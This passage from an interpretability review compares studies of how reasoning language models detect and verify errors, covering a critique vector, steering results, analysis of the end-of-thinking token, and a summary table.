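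Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or solved the problems again after ending their reasoning. The models still recovered when the problems were newly written, when the question was hidden, and when the answer had to begin "Based on my thinking above". These results make the simplest form of each explanation less likely, but a weaker version of the second remains possible. The faulty reasoning still contains the 3 and the 4, so a model that restates the solution can write 3 + 4 = 7 because that is how the sum usually continues, replacing the error without detecting it.

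To look for a detection signal, the researchers compared two runs on each of 1,000 GSM8K training problems. Both ended in the right answer, but one had recovered from an inserted error and the other had reasoned correctly throughout. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the final answer and subtracted:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( h^{\,\ell}_{\text{recovered}}(q) - h^{\,\ell}_{\text{correct}}(q) \right)$$

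Here $q$ is a problem from the set $Q$, and $\ell$ is the layer. Phan and colleagues call $v_\ell$ the critique vector. The logit lens connects it with "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" in Qwen3-4B, and with "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually" in the 32-billion-parameter R1 model. The mixture of English and Chinese is similar to that in the Countdown model's late layers. The words differ a little, because several mark a contrast rather than pass judgement. An answer that contradicts the text before it might make such words more likely even if nothing had checked that text.

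Linear probes separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.996 or higher. This result alone means little because only one kind has an error in its context. In an appendix, the researchers show that recovered and unrecovered runs also differ, although both contain inserted errors. The critique vector would be easier to interpret if they had computed it from that comparison, because the presence of an error would then largely cancel out.

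The steering results are better evidence that the vector is related to finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, a model reads a worked solution and names the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. Adding the critique vector at a strength of 1 raised accuracy on faulty solutions by about 5 points in all four models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. When Qwen3-4B continued GSM8K solutions containing inserted errors, adding the vector raised its final accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered final accuracy to slightly above 50%.

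The steered Qwen3-4B also flagged more correct solutions as wrong, so some of the improvement in error detection may come from a greater tendency to report errors rather than better judgement. Its overall error-detection score still rose, so this tendency probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. On ordinary problems, steering mostly produced small gains. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.6% on MATH-500 but fell from 71.3% to 70.3% on GSM8K. The GSM8K figures should be treated with caution, because elsewhere the paper reports that the same model solved about 93% of the problems without steering. The two experiments sampled answers differently, but that would not normally explain a 20-point difference.

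This is a much broader causal test than the three steered Countdown traces. It also measures something closer to prior-based verification, since no prompt states that 3 + 4 is 7. It does not identify which heads or neurons produce the vector.

### What happens after a check

The Countdown model ends its search when it accepts a result, much as a reasoning model ends its reasoning by writing a specific token. An informal 2026 analysis of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K traced that token mainly to feed-forward layers near the output. Layer 27 of 28 alone supplied about 40% of the token's score. The attention heads contributed little directly, but they may still contribute indirectly by feeding the late layers. The heads in the Countdown model also act many layers before the verdict.

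The analysis then tested what makes the model stop reasoning. It inserted the sentence stating the model's final answer earlier in the reasoning, at a point where the model could already give the right answer if forced to. The model stopped reasoning right after it in 94% of cases. This fell to 8% when the sentence contained a different number, and to 16% when the original sentence was inserted before the model could give the right answer. Switching off the four most important feed-forward layers at the ends of sentences left the model unable to stop but had little effect on how well it predicted text.

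The model seems to compare the written number with one it has worked out itself. If so, this is the closest match in a general model to the Countdown check, except that the target is in the hidden states instead of the prompt. However, the reasoning before the insertion may already contain the right number as the result of a calculation. A number-matching head could then compare the written number with that earlier one, which would make the check context-based. Repeating the test only on texts that do not yet contain the right number would settle this.

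The stopping signal was also hard to steer along a single direction. Copying the entire hidden state from the real stopping point to an earlier point transferred the decision in about 99% of cases, but steering along the best single direction had only about a fifth of that effect. The Countdown probe's "solved" direction might be similarly incomplete.

Some methods shorten a model's reasoning by inserting the end-of-thinking token, but Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that the model does not always then move cleanly to its answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their stopping experiment by taking the intermediate answer directly from the text.

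A written check might have no influence on the answer that follows. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) tests this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs from peg to peg without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved about 95% of the puzzles. The researchers then corrected mistaken checks in some of the written reasoning and corrupted correct checks in others. These edits changed how often the final solution was right. No one has reported the same kind of edit to the Countdown model's verdicts.

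The gpt-oss models use a mixture of experts, so each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, and the model activates only a few of them for each token. The study found that a small set of these experts had strong causal effects on verification, and that their combined outputs could make the model start verifying. Feed-forward components therefore matter to verification here too, but these outputs prompt the model to carry out a check, whereas the Countdown model's success neurons promote a particular verdict. The Tower of Hanoi is only a partial test of prior-based verification, because its prompt normally states the rules and the goal.

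### Resemblance and identity

To show that two models share a mechanism, researchers would need to find parts that do the same job in both, by the same steps. Finding a correctness signal in each is not enough, since many different computations could produce one. Lee and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both studied the 14-billion-parameter R1 model, so a shared mechanism could be tested for directly within that one network. A researcher could insert an arithmetic error, let the model begin its final answer, and switch off the target-attending heads. If the model still recovered from the error but failed to verify Countdown results, the two checks would depend on different heads. If both checks failed, and switching off matched control heads had no such effect, that would be evidence of a shared component. Researchers could also test whether adding the critique vector makes the model reject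 correct Countdown results.

None of the studies included a test of this kind, so the similarities to the Countdown model listed below do not show that the models share a circuit.

| Study | Readable correctness signal | A few decisive heads | Feed-forward layers that express the verdict | Causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Countdown model | yes, just before the verdict | three, for accepting correct results | in part; "this" still leads without the success neurons | heads and neurons switched off; three steered traces |
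| *The Validation Gap* | the correct sum, in higher layers | six, for noticing that numbers differ | late layers are in the circuit, with no separate test | head outputs swapped; late hidden state added to an early layer |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | no, only the type of reasoning step | no, 7 to 38% of heads | not examined | heads steered, with the least predictive heads as a control |
| Dutta and colleagues | yes, but before any answer exists | eight, for starting a derivation | not examined | heads steered, with random heads, random directions and reversal |
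| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | yes, at intermediate answers | not examined | not examined | none on the hidden states |
| Phan and colleagues | yes, mixed with signs of the inserted error | not examined | not examined | steering in both directions |
| Analysis of the end-of-thinking token | no single direction is enough to trigger stopping | none found; little direct contribution | yes, for stopping | answers inserted; layers switched off; hidden states swapped |
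| *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* | not examined | not examined | a few experts, for starting a check | written checks edited; experts' outputs used to induce checking |
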